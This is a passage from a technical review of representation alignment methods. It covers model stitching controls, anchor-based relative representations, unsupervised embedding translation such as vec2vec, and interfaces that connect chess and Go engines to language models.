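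*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of kernel alignment, the family of similarity scores that includes CKA. High alignment therefore gives some assurance that stitching will work, but the self-stitching experiment shows that stitching can work without a high score.

Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Stitching layers trained on the task outperformed those that kept the directions in which the activations varied most. The receiver's later layers evidently rely on some directions in which the activations vary little, and CKA and least-squares fits give those directions little weight.

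### What a working stitch leaves open

A stitched network works if the sender's activations contain what the receiver's later layers need for the task, in a form the stitching layer can extract. This is a much weaker condition than having the same representation. For example, if the task is to label images in ten classes, a well-separated cluster of sender activations for each class is enough. The stitching layer can then move each cluster to where the receiver will label it correctly, regardless of what caused the clusters to form.

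Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of a sender network could be stitched to much earlier layers of a receiver with high accuracy, even though these layers have very different functions. This may be because a late layer has already mostly separated the classes, which leaves the receiver little to do. They suggest that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but lead to similar results.

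Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether stitching could identify matching layers in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. Within a single network, every layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly, both within a network and between networks that differed only in their random initialization.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, vision transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, vision transformer |
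|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Error of the direct match | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

Some of the failures of task loss matching could be near-ties, where several layers restore almost full accuracy and small random differences decide which one comes first. But near-ties would also mean that accuracy hardly distinguishes between layers that do different things. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally produces, and concluded that task loss matching tends to create such activations, which happen to make the receiver give the right answer.

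### Networks trained on different cues

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built networks that they knew relied on different information. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour, with the other feature varying at random in each case. For stitching, they used images in which each digit always had its own colour, so either cue gave the right answer.

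The two networks met the usual standard for compatibility at every layer tested. Alone, the digit network was 97.8% accurate on these images, and with the colour network's early layers it was 99.9% accurate. The result was the same when the early layers came from a network trained only on plain coloured squares.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested a stitching layer on plain coloured squares, with a receiver that had learned only from grey digits. The stitched network assigned colours to their designated digits with 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the sender with random numbers arranged in ten clusters, one per digit, and the stitched network again matched the receiver's normal accuracy.

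In a further test, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the stitched network had to classify a picture of a 7 as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. A stitching layer can therefore learn whatever correspondence its training labels impose, even one that mistranslates every concept.

They repeated the approach with larger networks. The table gives the percentage accuracy for different cut points. The stylised network learned from ImageNet photographs altered to have misleading textures, so it had to rely more on shape.

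| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 5 | 4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten ImageNet classes to birdsong | 15 | 19 | 25 | 46 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| ImageNet to stylised | 58 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylised to ImageNet | 11 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

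These results are more mixed than those with digits. Ten classes of photographs could replace ten birdsongs only at the final layer, where the rest of the receiver is a linear classifier. Stitching there amounts to training a new linear classifier on the photographs' features, so success provides no information about birdsong. At the first three blocks, with most of the receiver's processing still to come, accuracy was between 15% and 25%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The noise result is harder to dismiss, because stitching already worked at the third block. But well-separated clusters are much easier to classify than photographs, so exceeding the receiver's 76% accuracy is not impressive.

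Huh and colleagues cite successful stitching as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis. Smith and colleagues reject convergence as an explanation of their own results, because random clusters contain no model of reality. They think stitching worked because the activations were well clustered, and found that accuracy dropped when they added enough noise to blur the clusters. Stitching accuracy alone therefore can't establish that networks represent similar things, although the networks in earlier stitching studies may still do so.

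### Controls for stitching

One possible remedy is to restrict the stitching layer further. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. With a mild penalty, the colour and digit networks could still be stitched with at least 99.9% accuracy. Stronger penalties also prevented a network from being stitched to itself, so no penalty strength ruled out the false match while allowing the true one. Allowing only rotations wouldn't necessarily help either. If ten cluster centres are all equally far apart, some rotation or reflection can rearrange them in any order, including one that moves the centre for 7s to the centre for 8s.

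Stitching in both directions can reveal that one network retains more information than the other. Features from the ImageNet network could be stitched into the stylised network, but not the reverse, possibly because the stylised network was less accurate to begin with. However, the colour and digit networks could be stitched in both directions, so success both ways doesn't prove that two networks use the same information.

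Comparing trained senders with untrained ones tests whether the stitching layer is learning the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained senders at later layers, which suggests that the stitching layer was not learning most of the task itself there. At early layers the penalty was low, so compatibility at those layers is weak evidence that training made two networks alike. The same limit applies to the animal-and-object network, since part of the compatibility of its early layers may not depend on what it learned. When Bansal and colleagues retrained all the later layers instead of a single stitching layer, the results could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

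An untrained network is still the wrong control for the colour experiment. Its activations don't form clean clusters by class, so the clustered noise would pass this control even though it represents nothing. Shifted labels are a better check, because if a stitch works as well with them as with the right labels, its accuracy is no evidence that the two networks already agreed on the classes. The difference between the two accuracies would be more informative than either alone.

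Testing on shifted data, in which cues that used to occur together no longer do, addresses the problem most directly. A stitching layer trained on images where every 7 is on the same colour could be tested on images with random colours. If the stitched network relied only on colour, it would be right about one time in ten. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* likewise attributes the misleading results to ordinary stitching ignoring invariances, the changes in the input that leave a network's response unchanged. Changing only the colour should not affect a digit network's response, but it should affect a colour network's. Researchers can only run such a test if they know which cues to separate, which is easy with coloured digits but much harder with a chess engine whose features may have no names.

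Direct matching is another check that doesn't require knowing the cues. A colour network could predict the digit network's average activations for a 7, but not how they differ between two handwritten 7s on the same background. The remaining error would show that the colour network lacked some information, at least in layers where the digit network still distinguishes individual 7s.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random weights sometimes reached a poor solution, while training from the direct match consistently did well. The measured accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the best stitching layer could achieve.

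### Networks with no task in common

Stitching normally depends on a task that both networks can perform. A chess engine such as Leela and a language model have no such task, but a researcher could use the language model's own training loss instead. For instance, a stitching layer could feed Leela's activations into the language model and be trained to help it predict commentary on the position. Success would show that the activations contain something useful for predicting commentary, but that might only be the locations of the pieces, which the layer could also get from an untrained engine or from the board itself. The result would be evidence that Leela's training contributed something only if Leela's activations improved the predictions more than either of these alternatives did.

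Plausible output from a stitched network isn't enough to show that the two original networks share structure. Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder trained to compress pictures of clothing to a decoder trained to reconstruct handwritten digits. Because the two networks had no task in common, the researchers trained the stitching layer to match each clothing image's encoding to that of some digit. The stitched network turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits. A frozen decoder tends to produce the kind of output it was trained on, so a frozen language model would probably produce fluent commentary from a chess engine's activations even if the map between them had scrambled their meaning.

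Matching networks directly on paired examples, such as chess positions and their written descriptions, can replace a shared loss. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) uses such correspondences to stitch networks, including policies, without training on the task.

The researcher could also choose a few questions that both networks have the information to answer. For example, they could train the stitching layer so that the language model outputs who is winning, then, without retraining the layer, test whether the model also outputs which king is exposed. The earlier map from the evaluation s to a material lead of s/2 would pass the first test but fail the second, because it assigns the same king safety to every position.

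## Aligning networks with few or no paired examples

A stitching layer can learn a false correspondence from its training labels. A method that uses few paired examples is less able to do this, and a method that uses none can rely only on structure the networks already share. An alignment that works with less supervision is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure.

A linear map can fit a small enough set of pairs exactly even if the targets are random, but a rotation or reflection with a shift can fit 300 pairs exactly only if all 44,850 distances between those inputs are the same in both networks. Without pairs, the inputs must also be arranged irregularly for the distances to determine the map. If both networks spread their inputs evenly over a sphere, every rotation would make the two spheres coincide, and there would be no way to tell which rotation was right.

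### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every input by its similarity to each of them. If E(x) is a network's vector for the input x and a₁, …, aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

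r(x) = (cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₖ))),

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Two networks of different widths can use the same anchors, and each entry then has the same meaning in both.

Suppose a network represents an input as (1, 0) and two anchors as (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). The input is at 90 degrees to the first anchor and 45 degrees to the second, so its relative representation is (0, 0.707). In a second network, every vector is rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. The input becomes (0, 2) and the anchors (−2, 0) and (−1.414, 1.414), but the relative representation is still (0, 0.707).

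A third network triples the first coordinate of every representation in the original. The input is now (3, 0) and the second anchor is (2.121, 0.707), so their cosine similarity rises from 0.707 to 0.949. A linear map could still align this network with the original by dividing the third network's first coordinate by three, but their relative representations differ. Matching relative representations are therefore evidence of a closer similarity than the existence of a linear map is.

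Shifting the vectors also changes the relative representation. Adding 1 to the second coordinate of all the original vectors, for example, makes it (0.707, 0.924). Moschella and colleagues therefore assume that the vectors are centred, which the normalisation steps in many networks roughly ensure.

Their first test used two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 random words as anchors and about 20,000 words in all. They took each word's relative representation in one set and searched for the closest match in the other. The closest match was usually the same word, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 means that the same word always came first. With the raw vectors, the average was 0.00. The neighbours matched less well, and the two lists of ten nearest words shared only 34–39% of their combined entries.

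### Stitching without a trained layer

To stitch networks with this method, researchers train the decoder, the later part of a network, on relative representations from one encoder. They then replace that encoder with another, without further training.

Moschella and colleagues first tested autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image and a decoder reconstructs it. Exchanging encoders between ordinary autoencoders raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 101. With relative representations, the error rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Decoders trained on relative representations could therefore use an encoder from another autoencoder, although the reconstructions were less accurate.

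They then exchanged text encoders that differed in language or architecture. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy (100 is perfect). The first column of scores is for relative representations from the encoder the decoder was trained with.

| Change of encoder | Task | Original encoder | New encoder, raw activations | New encoder, relative representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
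| English to Spanish | Positive or negative review | 90 | 44 | 83 |
| English to French | Positive or negative review | 90 | 54 | 78 |
| English to Japanese | Positive or negative review | 90 | 49 | 66 |
| Different architecture or training | Type of question | 88 | 21 | 76 |
| Different architecture or training | Topic of Wikipedia entry | 97 | 7 | 80 |
| Different architecture or training | Positive or negative review | 85 | 50 | 72 |
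| Different architecture or training | Number of stars in review | 49 | 19 | 33 |

The anchors for the language tests were English reviews and their machine translations. Moschella and colleagues also tried using 768 Wikipedia sentences that exist in all four languages as anchors, and the scores were 79 for Spanish, 70 for French and 66 for Japanese. The anchors therefore don't have to resemble the task data.

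Fine distinctions transferred less well than broad ones. A classifier built on one vision transformer kept 89% of its score on another transformer's relative representations when choosing among 20 broad categories, but only 57% when choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. This is consistent with partial convergence, although errors of any kind are more likely to cause a wrong choice when there are 1,000 categories.

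Anchors don't remove every weakness of ordinary stitching. The digit and colour networks of Smith and colleagues might pass this test too. Suppose each network forms ten equally spaced clusters, and every anchor shows a digit on its designated colour. In both networks, an image of a 7 on red would be close to the matching anchors and equally far from the others. The relative representations would match even though one network detects only colour.

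### Fitting a direct map from anchors

A frozen language model can't use relative representations directly, because its later layers learned to process ordinary activations. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the anchors to estimate a map from one network's activations to the other's. The receiving layers need no retraining, as long as multiplying all their inputs by a positive number doesn't change their answer.

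If the map must be a rotation or reflection, it can be calculated in one step. The matrices A and B hold the anchors' centred vectors from the two networks, with one row per anchor. The singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches. Leaving out Σ gives W = UVᵀ, the rotation or reflection that brings the rows of AW as close as possible to those of B. Moschella's doctoral thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), compares this kind of map with linear and affine ones, and also applies relative representations to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

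A later method, *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024), goes through the relative representation and back. In the worked example, the input's relative representation is (0, 0.707), and the second network's anchors point in the directions (−1, 0) and (−0.707, 0.707). The translated vector (u, v) must therefore satisfy

−u = 0 and −0.707u + 0.707v = 0.707,

which gives (0, 1). This is the right direction, since the second network represents the input as (0, 2). Cosine similarity discards the length, so the method also relies on the receiving layers being insensitive to scale.

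The choice of anchors limits both methods. If there are fewer independent anchors than dimensions, some directions remain undetermined. For Leela's vectors of 1,024 numbers, the equations in the example would require at least 1,024 anchors. If anchors point in nearly the same direction, small differences between the networks produce large errors in the solution. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* leaves open what to do when no matching anchors exist.

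### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used no paired examples. Their method, vec2vec, translates between networks' text embeddings, the single vectors that represent whole passages and that search systems use to compare texts. They propose a "strong" Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks trained with the same objective and modality become similar enough for a translation to be learned without pairs. This is a stronger claim than the original hypothesis, but it covers fewer networks.

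In the main experiments, vec2vec received a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different passages. It consists of small neural networks that translate each model's vectors into a shared representation and from there into either model's vectors. Training combines four requirements:

1. Other networks, called discriminators, try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the shared representations of one model from those of the other. The translator learns to make this impossible.
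2. A vector converted to the shared representation and back to its own model should return unchanged.
3. A vector translated into the other model and back should also return unchanged.
4. The dot products between texts should stay consistent after translation.

A translator can meet the first three requirements and still mix up clusters systematically. If both models have equally large clusters for cookery and sport, it could swap the two when translating into the other model and swap them again when translating back. The fourth requirement could detect this error if, for example, cookery is closer to gardening than sport is.

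Jha and colleagues tested five text-embedding models and, separately, the text encoder of CLIP. They searched all the test texts for each translated vector's true counterpart. Three of the five models started from the same pretrained network, BERT, and their vectors nearly always matched without translation, so pairs among those three don't test the method. The table covers the other pairs.

| Test | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of correct text |
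|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text as in training | 82–100% | 1.0–2.9 out of 8,192 |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 1.0–13.4 out of 800 |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 18–1,414 out of 8,192 |
| To or from CLIP | 0–72% | 4.5–3,233 out of 8,192 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096 out of 8,192. The first row is strong evidence that text-embedding models share structure well beyond broad topics, since the method had to identify individual passages. The results on medical records show that a translation learned on one kind of text can fail on another. For one pair of BERT-based models, vec2vec reduced the share of correct matches on these records from 98% to 54%.

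The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target is much less informative. Jha and colleagues claim values of up to 0.96 in their introduction, while their main results reach 0.92. But for one pair of models, a baseline that almost never found the right text had the same cosine similarity as vec2vec, 0.83. If all of a model's vectors share a large component, even vectors for unrelated texts will be similar.

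Training was also unstable. Jha and colleagues repeated it from 15 random starts. For a related pair of models, 14 runs ranked the correct text first at least 80% of the time, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair. The main results come from the best of several starts, so the procedure isn't entirely unsupervised if researchers need known pairs to recognise a good run.

This instability also makes it harder to interpret an experiment that tested which requirements matter. Leaving out the third requirement, the fourth, or the discriminators on the shared representation reduced correct matches from 91% to 0%. Most runs for unrelated models can fail even with every requirement in place, so bad starts may have caused some of these failures.

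vec2vec's accuracy also depended on the amount of data. With a million embeddings from one model but only 10,000 from the second, it ranked the right text first 1% of the time. With 50,000 from the second, it did so 81% of the time.

### When a nearly rigid map is enough

Vec2vec's translator is a multilayer network, so its success doesn't show that a simple map exists. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method creates its own anchors:

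1. Centre each model's vectors, scale them to unit length and divide them into 20 clusters.
2. Compute the similarities between cluster centres within each model, then find the matching of clusters that makes the two sets of similarities agree best.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors for relative representations. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and combine the results, because any single matching may contain errors.
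4. Pair each vector from the first model with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the second, and fit a rotation or reflection to these approximate pairs.
5. Apply the map, find new neighbours and fit again, many times over.

The second step matches clusters between the models by comparing the similarities within each model. Suppose one model has clusters for cookery, gardening and tax law, with similarities of 0.6 between cookery and gardening, 0.3 between gardening and tax law, and 0.1 between cookery and tax law. The other model has three unnamed clusters, with similarities of 0.3 between 1 and 2, 0.6 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3. The two sets of similarities agree only if cluster 1 is gardening, cluster 2 is tax law and cluster 3 is cookery. If all three similarities were equal, any matching would fit. With 20 clusters, each model has 190 similarities that can be used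 to distinguish about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings.

Dar used about 26,000 embeddings from each model, again from different texts. The correct text came first 96–100% of the time. Each run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. For the hardest pair in the original experiment, the linear map was right 96% of the time, compared with 82% for vec2vec. Failures were rare and mild. For one pair of models, some runs settled on a worse solution with about 90% correct matches, and using 30 clusters made this less common.

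These results are the best evidence so far that separately trained networks can differ by little more than a rotation, but they come from favourable conditions. All five models turn text into embeddings for search and comparison. At least two, E5 and GTE, learned by contrastive training, for which theory predicts agreement up to rotation under some conditions. Dar's comparison also used the kind of text vec2vec was trained on, where vec2vec had already done well.

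### Matching images to words without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the harder task of aligning vision models with language models. For each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many images and a language model's vectors over descriptions. They then discarded the labels and tried to recover them using only the similarities between vectors.

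Let Xᵢⱼ be the similarity between image categories i and j, and Yᵢⱼ the similarity between text categories i and j. The task is to find the matching π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j)),

where l penalises differences, for example by squaring them. This is the same kind of problem as Dar's matching of clusters, and it quickly becomes intractable. Ten categories already have 3.6 million possible matchings, and Schnaus and colleagues report that a leading commercial solver fails on problems with fewer than 30 categories.

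Their own solver also calculates a lower bound on the mismatch. If a matching reaches that bound, no other matching is better, so any wrong labels must come from how the two networks arrange the categories rather than from an incomplete search.

Schnaus and colleagues tested 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets. They could match many sets of categories better than chance, and their method could classify images without any labelled examples. Accuracy varied considerably with the choice of categories, so they developed a way to find sets that were likely to work. Success on those sets shows that some shared structure exists, but arbitrary sets of concepts would generally match less well.

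Part of the signal used in blind matching may not come from learning. When Schnaus and colleagues gradually shuffled correctly matched images and texts, the neighbour score between vision and language models fell steadily. The same happened with randomly initialised networks, so blind matching also needs an untrained baseline.

Averaging also removes the differences between individual images, so the test concerns only categories. Matching ten categories correctly would provide ten anchors, far too few to determine a map between spaces with hundreds of dimensions. This is a much weaker form of alignment than the near-perfect identification of individual passages by text-embedding models.

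### Anchors for a chess engine and a language model

Unpaired methods would face additional obstacles in chess. Vec2vec's hypothesis covers networks with the same objective and modality, and Leela and a language model share neither. Both vec2vec and Dar's method also need the two sets of inputs to cover similar content, but a collection of ordinary text would have clusters for cookery and tax law that match nothing in chess. Even if all the texts were about chess, a language model might group positions by opening while Leela groups them by who is winning, and matching the clusters would then produce false anchors.

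Paired anchors are easy to obtain, however, because a program can write out any legal position, which can then be given to the engine as a board and to the language model as text. Each network must also supply a single vector per input. Moschella and colleagues took theirs from a special token that their text encoders use to summarise a passage. Leela has a vector for each of the 64 squares, and averaging them could lose information about which piece stands where.

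The greater difficulty is that the language model's vector may represent only the wording of a description, not the position it describes. According to Moschella and colleagues, unfamiliar anchors work only if the encoder can handle them. The Wikipedia sentences worked for reviews because the encoders had learned from varied text. Leela can process any board, but a language model may process a list of pieces and squares without computing which pieces attack which.

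Suppose two positions differ only by a pawn whose absence leaves a king open to checkmate. Their descriptions are almost identical, so a language model that mainly encodes wording might give them a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the engine might give them 0.5. If one position is an anchor, the other's relative representation then differs between the networks precisely where the engine's knowledge would be useful. A fitted linear map wouldn't solve this, because it could only predict what the language model encodes. It might even do well on new positions by translating the number of pieces on the board.

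Using chess positions as anchors assumes that the language model can already reconstruct the board from text and infer at least some of what follows from it. Written commentary would require less of the model, since a phrase such as "White's king is exposed" states the concept. But then the commentator has already done the analysis, so the pairs supply part of the correspondence that the experiment was meant to find.

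Before aligning the networks, researchers could check this assumption by training a probe on the language model's activations for plain lists of pieces and testing whether the probe detects an exposed king in new positions. The lists should include pairs that differ by a single pawn, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising similar wording.

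## Learned interfaces from image encoders and game engines to language models

Researchers have connected frozen image encoders and chess engines to language models by training interfaces on far more examples than a set of anchors provides. Several of these interfaces work well, but what their success implies about shared structure depends on how much the interface had to learn and whether the language model also had to change.

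### One linear layer between images and text

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) tested the hypothesis that a language model's representations of concepts are equivalent, up to a linear map, to those of an image encoder. The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained only on text. A single linear layer converted the image encoder's vectors into input vectors for GPT-J, which then generated a caption. Both networks stayed frozen. GPT-J's input vectors have 4,096 numbers, so for an encoder whose vectors have 1,024, the layer has about 4.2 million weights.

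The study compared three encoders trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned from images alone, an NF-ResNet learned to assign category labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. All three conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, equally well. The encoders trained with labels or captions were better at conveying categories, such as whether the animal is a hippo or an elephant, and scored higher on standard captioning and question-answering tests.

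BEIT may still have encoded the difference between categories such as hippos and elephants, but in a form that only a nonlinear map could recover. Training on labels, by contrast, pushes an encoder to separate categories so that a weighted sum can tell them apart.

The experiment is also a weaker test of the hypothesis than it appears. It amounts to model stitching, with a linear map trained on the task to connect the image encoder to the language model's input. The vectors this map produces needn't resemble anything GPT-J would compute from a caption of the same image. The result shows that a language model can use a linear function of an image encoder's output, but not that the two models represent concepts equivalently.

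Later studies kept both networks frozen but trained the map between them for different tasks. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) trained linear layers in both directions, one from images to the language model's input and another from text to the image encoder's space. Mapping successfully in both directions is better evidence of convergence than doing so in one, but the layers are trained separately and need not be inverses of each other.

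*Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) also used a single linear layer and added a second training objective that pushes the image and text representations to contain the same information. This objective would have added little if captioning alone had already aligned them.

*Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024) mapped text to images with a small trained network. Training moved each caption's vector towards the vector of its own image and away from those of other images. Such a map can ignore directions in which the two networks differ, so it may find agreement that CKA misses. The finding that better language models align more closely with vision fits the trend Huh and colleagues reported, although later tests with more recent language models gave mixed results.

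### A chess engine's activations as extra tokens

An image encoder and a language model both deal with everyday objects, and people have described millions of images in words. A chess engine is further from language. Harini and colleagues connected one, Leela, to the language model Qwen3 in a system called LLAMIA.

While reasoning about a position, the language model can query the engine about that position or one that a candidate move would lead to. The engine returns a short text with its top moves, their probabilities and its evaluations. LLAMIA also takes the activations from the 14th of the engine's 15 layers, and a trained three-layer network turns them into 32 vectors of the same width as the language model's word vectors. Each vector takes up one place in the language model's input, and the model can attend to these vectors as it does to words.

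Training had two stages. The first trained only the three-layer network, on 5 million chess positions, and kept the language model frozen. The language model received the 32 vectors and a question about, for example, the position's evaluation, best continuation or legal moves, and training adjusted the network to make the model's answers correct. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the network and the whole language model together, using about 850,000 examples from the tasks on which LLAMIA was later tested. When Harini and colleagues skipped the first stage, the second was unstable for its first 40%.

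The table compares 14-billion-parameter versions of the system. For human moves, it gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly for players of a given rating. For puzzle difficulty and interest, it gives rank correlations with data from Lichess users, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored the commentary from 0 to 1.

| Version | Human moves | Puzzle difficulty | Puzzle interest | Commentary |
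|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Vectors from ChessCLIP, another board encoder | 39 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Engine's text, no training | 39 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Engine's text | 45 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Engine's activations, no reinforcement learning | 51 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LLAMIA | 53 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The text version in the fourth row is the main comparison for LLAMIA, since it had the same language model, engine and training data but received only text. Harini and colleagues call the gap between the two the verbalization debt. It was largest for puzzle interest, where the text version stayed close to chance. A larger language model didn't close the gap: LLAMIA, with 4 billion parameters and the engine's activations, reached 0.38 on puzzle interest, while the text version with 14 billion parameters stayed at 0.08.

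But the size of the debt depends on what the text contains. Harini and colleagues think that puzzle interest depends on the engine's probabilities for all the moves and on how its evaluations differ between them, and text can include those numbers. The tool that consults the engine evaluates every legal move at least once, so it could have returned a complete list instead of the top few moves. Without a comparison between the complete list and the short one, it isn't clear how much of the debt comes from using text at all rather than from using so little of it.

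Part of the commentary gap may also come from a fairly small model's limited ability to use text. GPT-5.1, given the engine's output as text and five examples, scored 0.55 on commentary, compared with 0.40 for the trained text version. But it did no better on puzzle interest, with a correlation of 0.10.

The paper's tables are inconsistent in several places. LLAMIA's accuracy on human moves in unusual conditions, such as time pressure, is 49% in one table and 57% in another. Its score for explaining single moves is 45.8 or 50.3, and its correlation with puzzle difficulty is 0.71 or 0.67. The cell for the share of puzzles GPT-5.1 solved contains the placeholder "XX.X". The text version's scores are the same throughout and lower than either figure for LLAMIA, so the errors don't reverse any comparison, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

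### Does the gain come from the engine?

LLAMIA could have improved simply because it had 32 extra vectors to compute with. To test this, Harini and colleagues retrained it with some of the 32 vectors swapped for vectors from unrelated positions. Swapping 4 lowered the correlation with puzzle interest from 0.52 to 0.46, and swapping 8 lowered it to 0.38. The number of vectors hadn't changed, so their content must matter. Harini and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards the text version, but 0.38 is far above the text version's 0.08, and they swapped at most a quarter of the vectors.

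A version without the engine's text did nearly as well as the full system, scoring 0.52 on puzzle interest and 0.73 on commentary. The activations therefore contained almost all the useful information in the text.

These tests show that the vectors have to describe the right position, but not that they have to come from a network that has learned to play chess. The ChessCLIP version comes closer to testing that, since it filled the same 32 places with vectors from a different board encoder. It did little better than the version with no engine, except on commentary.

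Harini and colleagues describe ChessCLIP as a raw board encoder, but *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) says it learns joint representations of boards and text, as CLIP does for images and text. If training alongside language were the main thing that made an encoder easy to connect, as the image results suggest, ChessCLIP should have done well. Its failure suggests that an encoder's knowledge of chess matters more. However, ChessCLIP also differs from Leela in its training data and objective, and those differences could also explain the failure.

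### A probe that was probably too weak

Harini and colleagues' small probe on Leela's activations matched only 14% of human moves. It did badly on the other tasks too, with a correlation of −0.07 with puzzle interest. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the activations barely contain the information, or that extracting it takes a language model with billions of parameters.

Another measurement makes that unlikely. Siu and Istead tested the same version of Leela, without further training, on a standard collection of human games, and its top-ranked move matched the human's 43% of the time. Leela computes that move from its 14th layer, using only one more layer and an output stage, so the 14th layer must contain enough information to predict human moves correctly about three times as often as the probe did.

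Harini and colleagues' own results support this. Linear probes on the 14th layer recovered the best move two plies ahead (a ply is one player's turn) 89% of the time. If that move is so easy to recover, the engine's preferred move should be recoverable too, and guessing it would beat 14%.

One possible cause is that the paper condensed the vectors for the 64 squares into a single vector for the engine's state, which could have lost the locations of the pieces. The paper doesn't explain how it condensed them. LLAMIA's bridge seems to start from the same condensed vector, but its language model also receives the position as text and could recover the locations from that. Whatever the cause, the probe is poor evidence about what Leela represents, including whether it represents the mistakes of weaker players.

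### Stronger engines and a second game

Harini and colleagues also retrained LLAMIA with weaker versions of Leela. The average score rose steadily with the engine's strength, from 38.7 with a version rated about 2,000 without search to 56.9 with the strongest, rated about 2,810. This is consistent with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which would predict that more capable engines are easier to connect. But a stronger engine also supplies better information, so the scores could rise even if its representations were no closer to the language model's.

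Two of the weaker engines are convolutional networks, while the others are transformers, like the language model. Increasing the language model from 4 to 14 billion parameters helped 2.4 to 3.1 times as much with the transformer engines as with the convolutional ones. Harini and colleagues warn that the transformers in the comparison are also larger, and that the three-layer bridge may suit transformer activations better.

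The larger convolutional engine and the smallest transformer are close in size, with 95 million and 109 million parameters, and in rating, at 2,180 and 2,250. With the small language model, they scored 40 and 41 on puzzle interest (where 100 is a perfect ranking), and with the large one, 46 and 55. This suggests that something about the transformer's activations suits a larger language model, though one pair of engines isn't enough to tell whether that is a shared way of representing chess or a better fit with the bridge.

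The same method worked for Go. Harini and colleagues connected Qwen3 to the Go engine KataGo through vectors for each of the board's 361 points and trained it to predict the moves of players at two levels. It predicted 48% and 50% of the moves correctly, compared with 36% and 39% for a version that received the engine's top moves as text.

### Cross-attention and generated questions

Bhaskar and colleagues built a larger connection for QUEEN and trained it for longer. They paired a newer version of Leela with SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers, and inserted 16 cross-attention blocks between the language model's layers. Later blocks draw on later layers of the engine. Each block has a gate that starts at zero, so the engine has no effect on the language model at first, and training gradually opens the gates. The blocks have about 470 million parameters, nearly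 twice as many as the engine.

A program generated questions about chess positions, with the correct answers. Both networks stayed frozen while the blocks learned to answer the questions. Training went through four kinds of question in turn.

| What the question is about | Example | Scheduled training steps | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 50,000 | 99.97% |
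| Moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 60,000 | 98.97% |
| The board after given moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 30,000 | 99.97% |
| Moves available after given moves | What attacks or defends d5 after the pawn goes to e4? | 100,000 | 96.07% |

At 256 examples per step, the full 240,000-step schedule uses about 61 million examples, although training could stop early at each stage.

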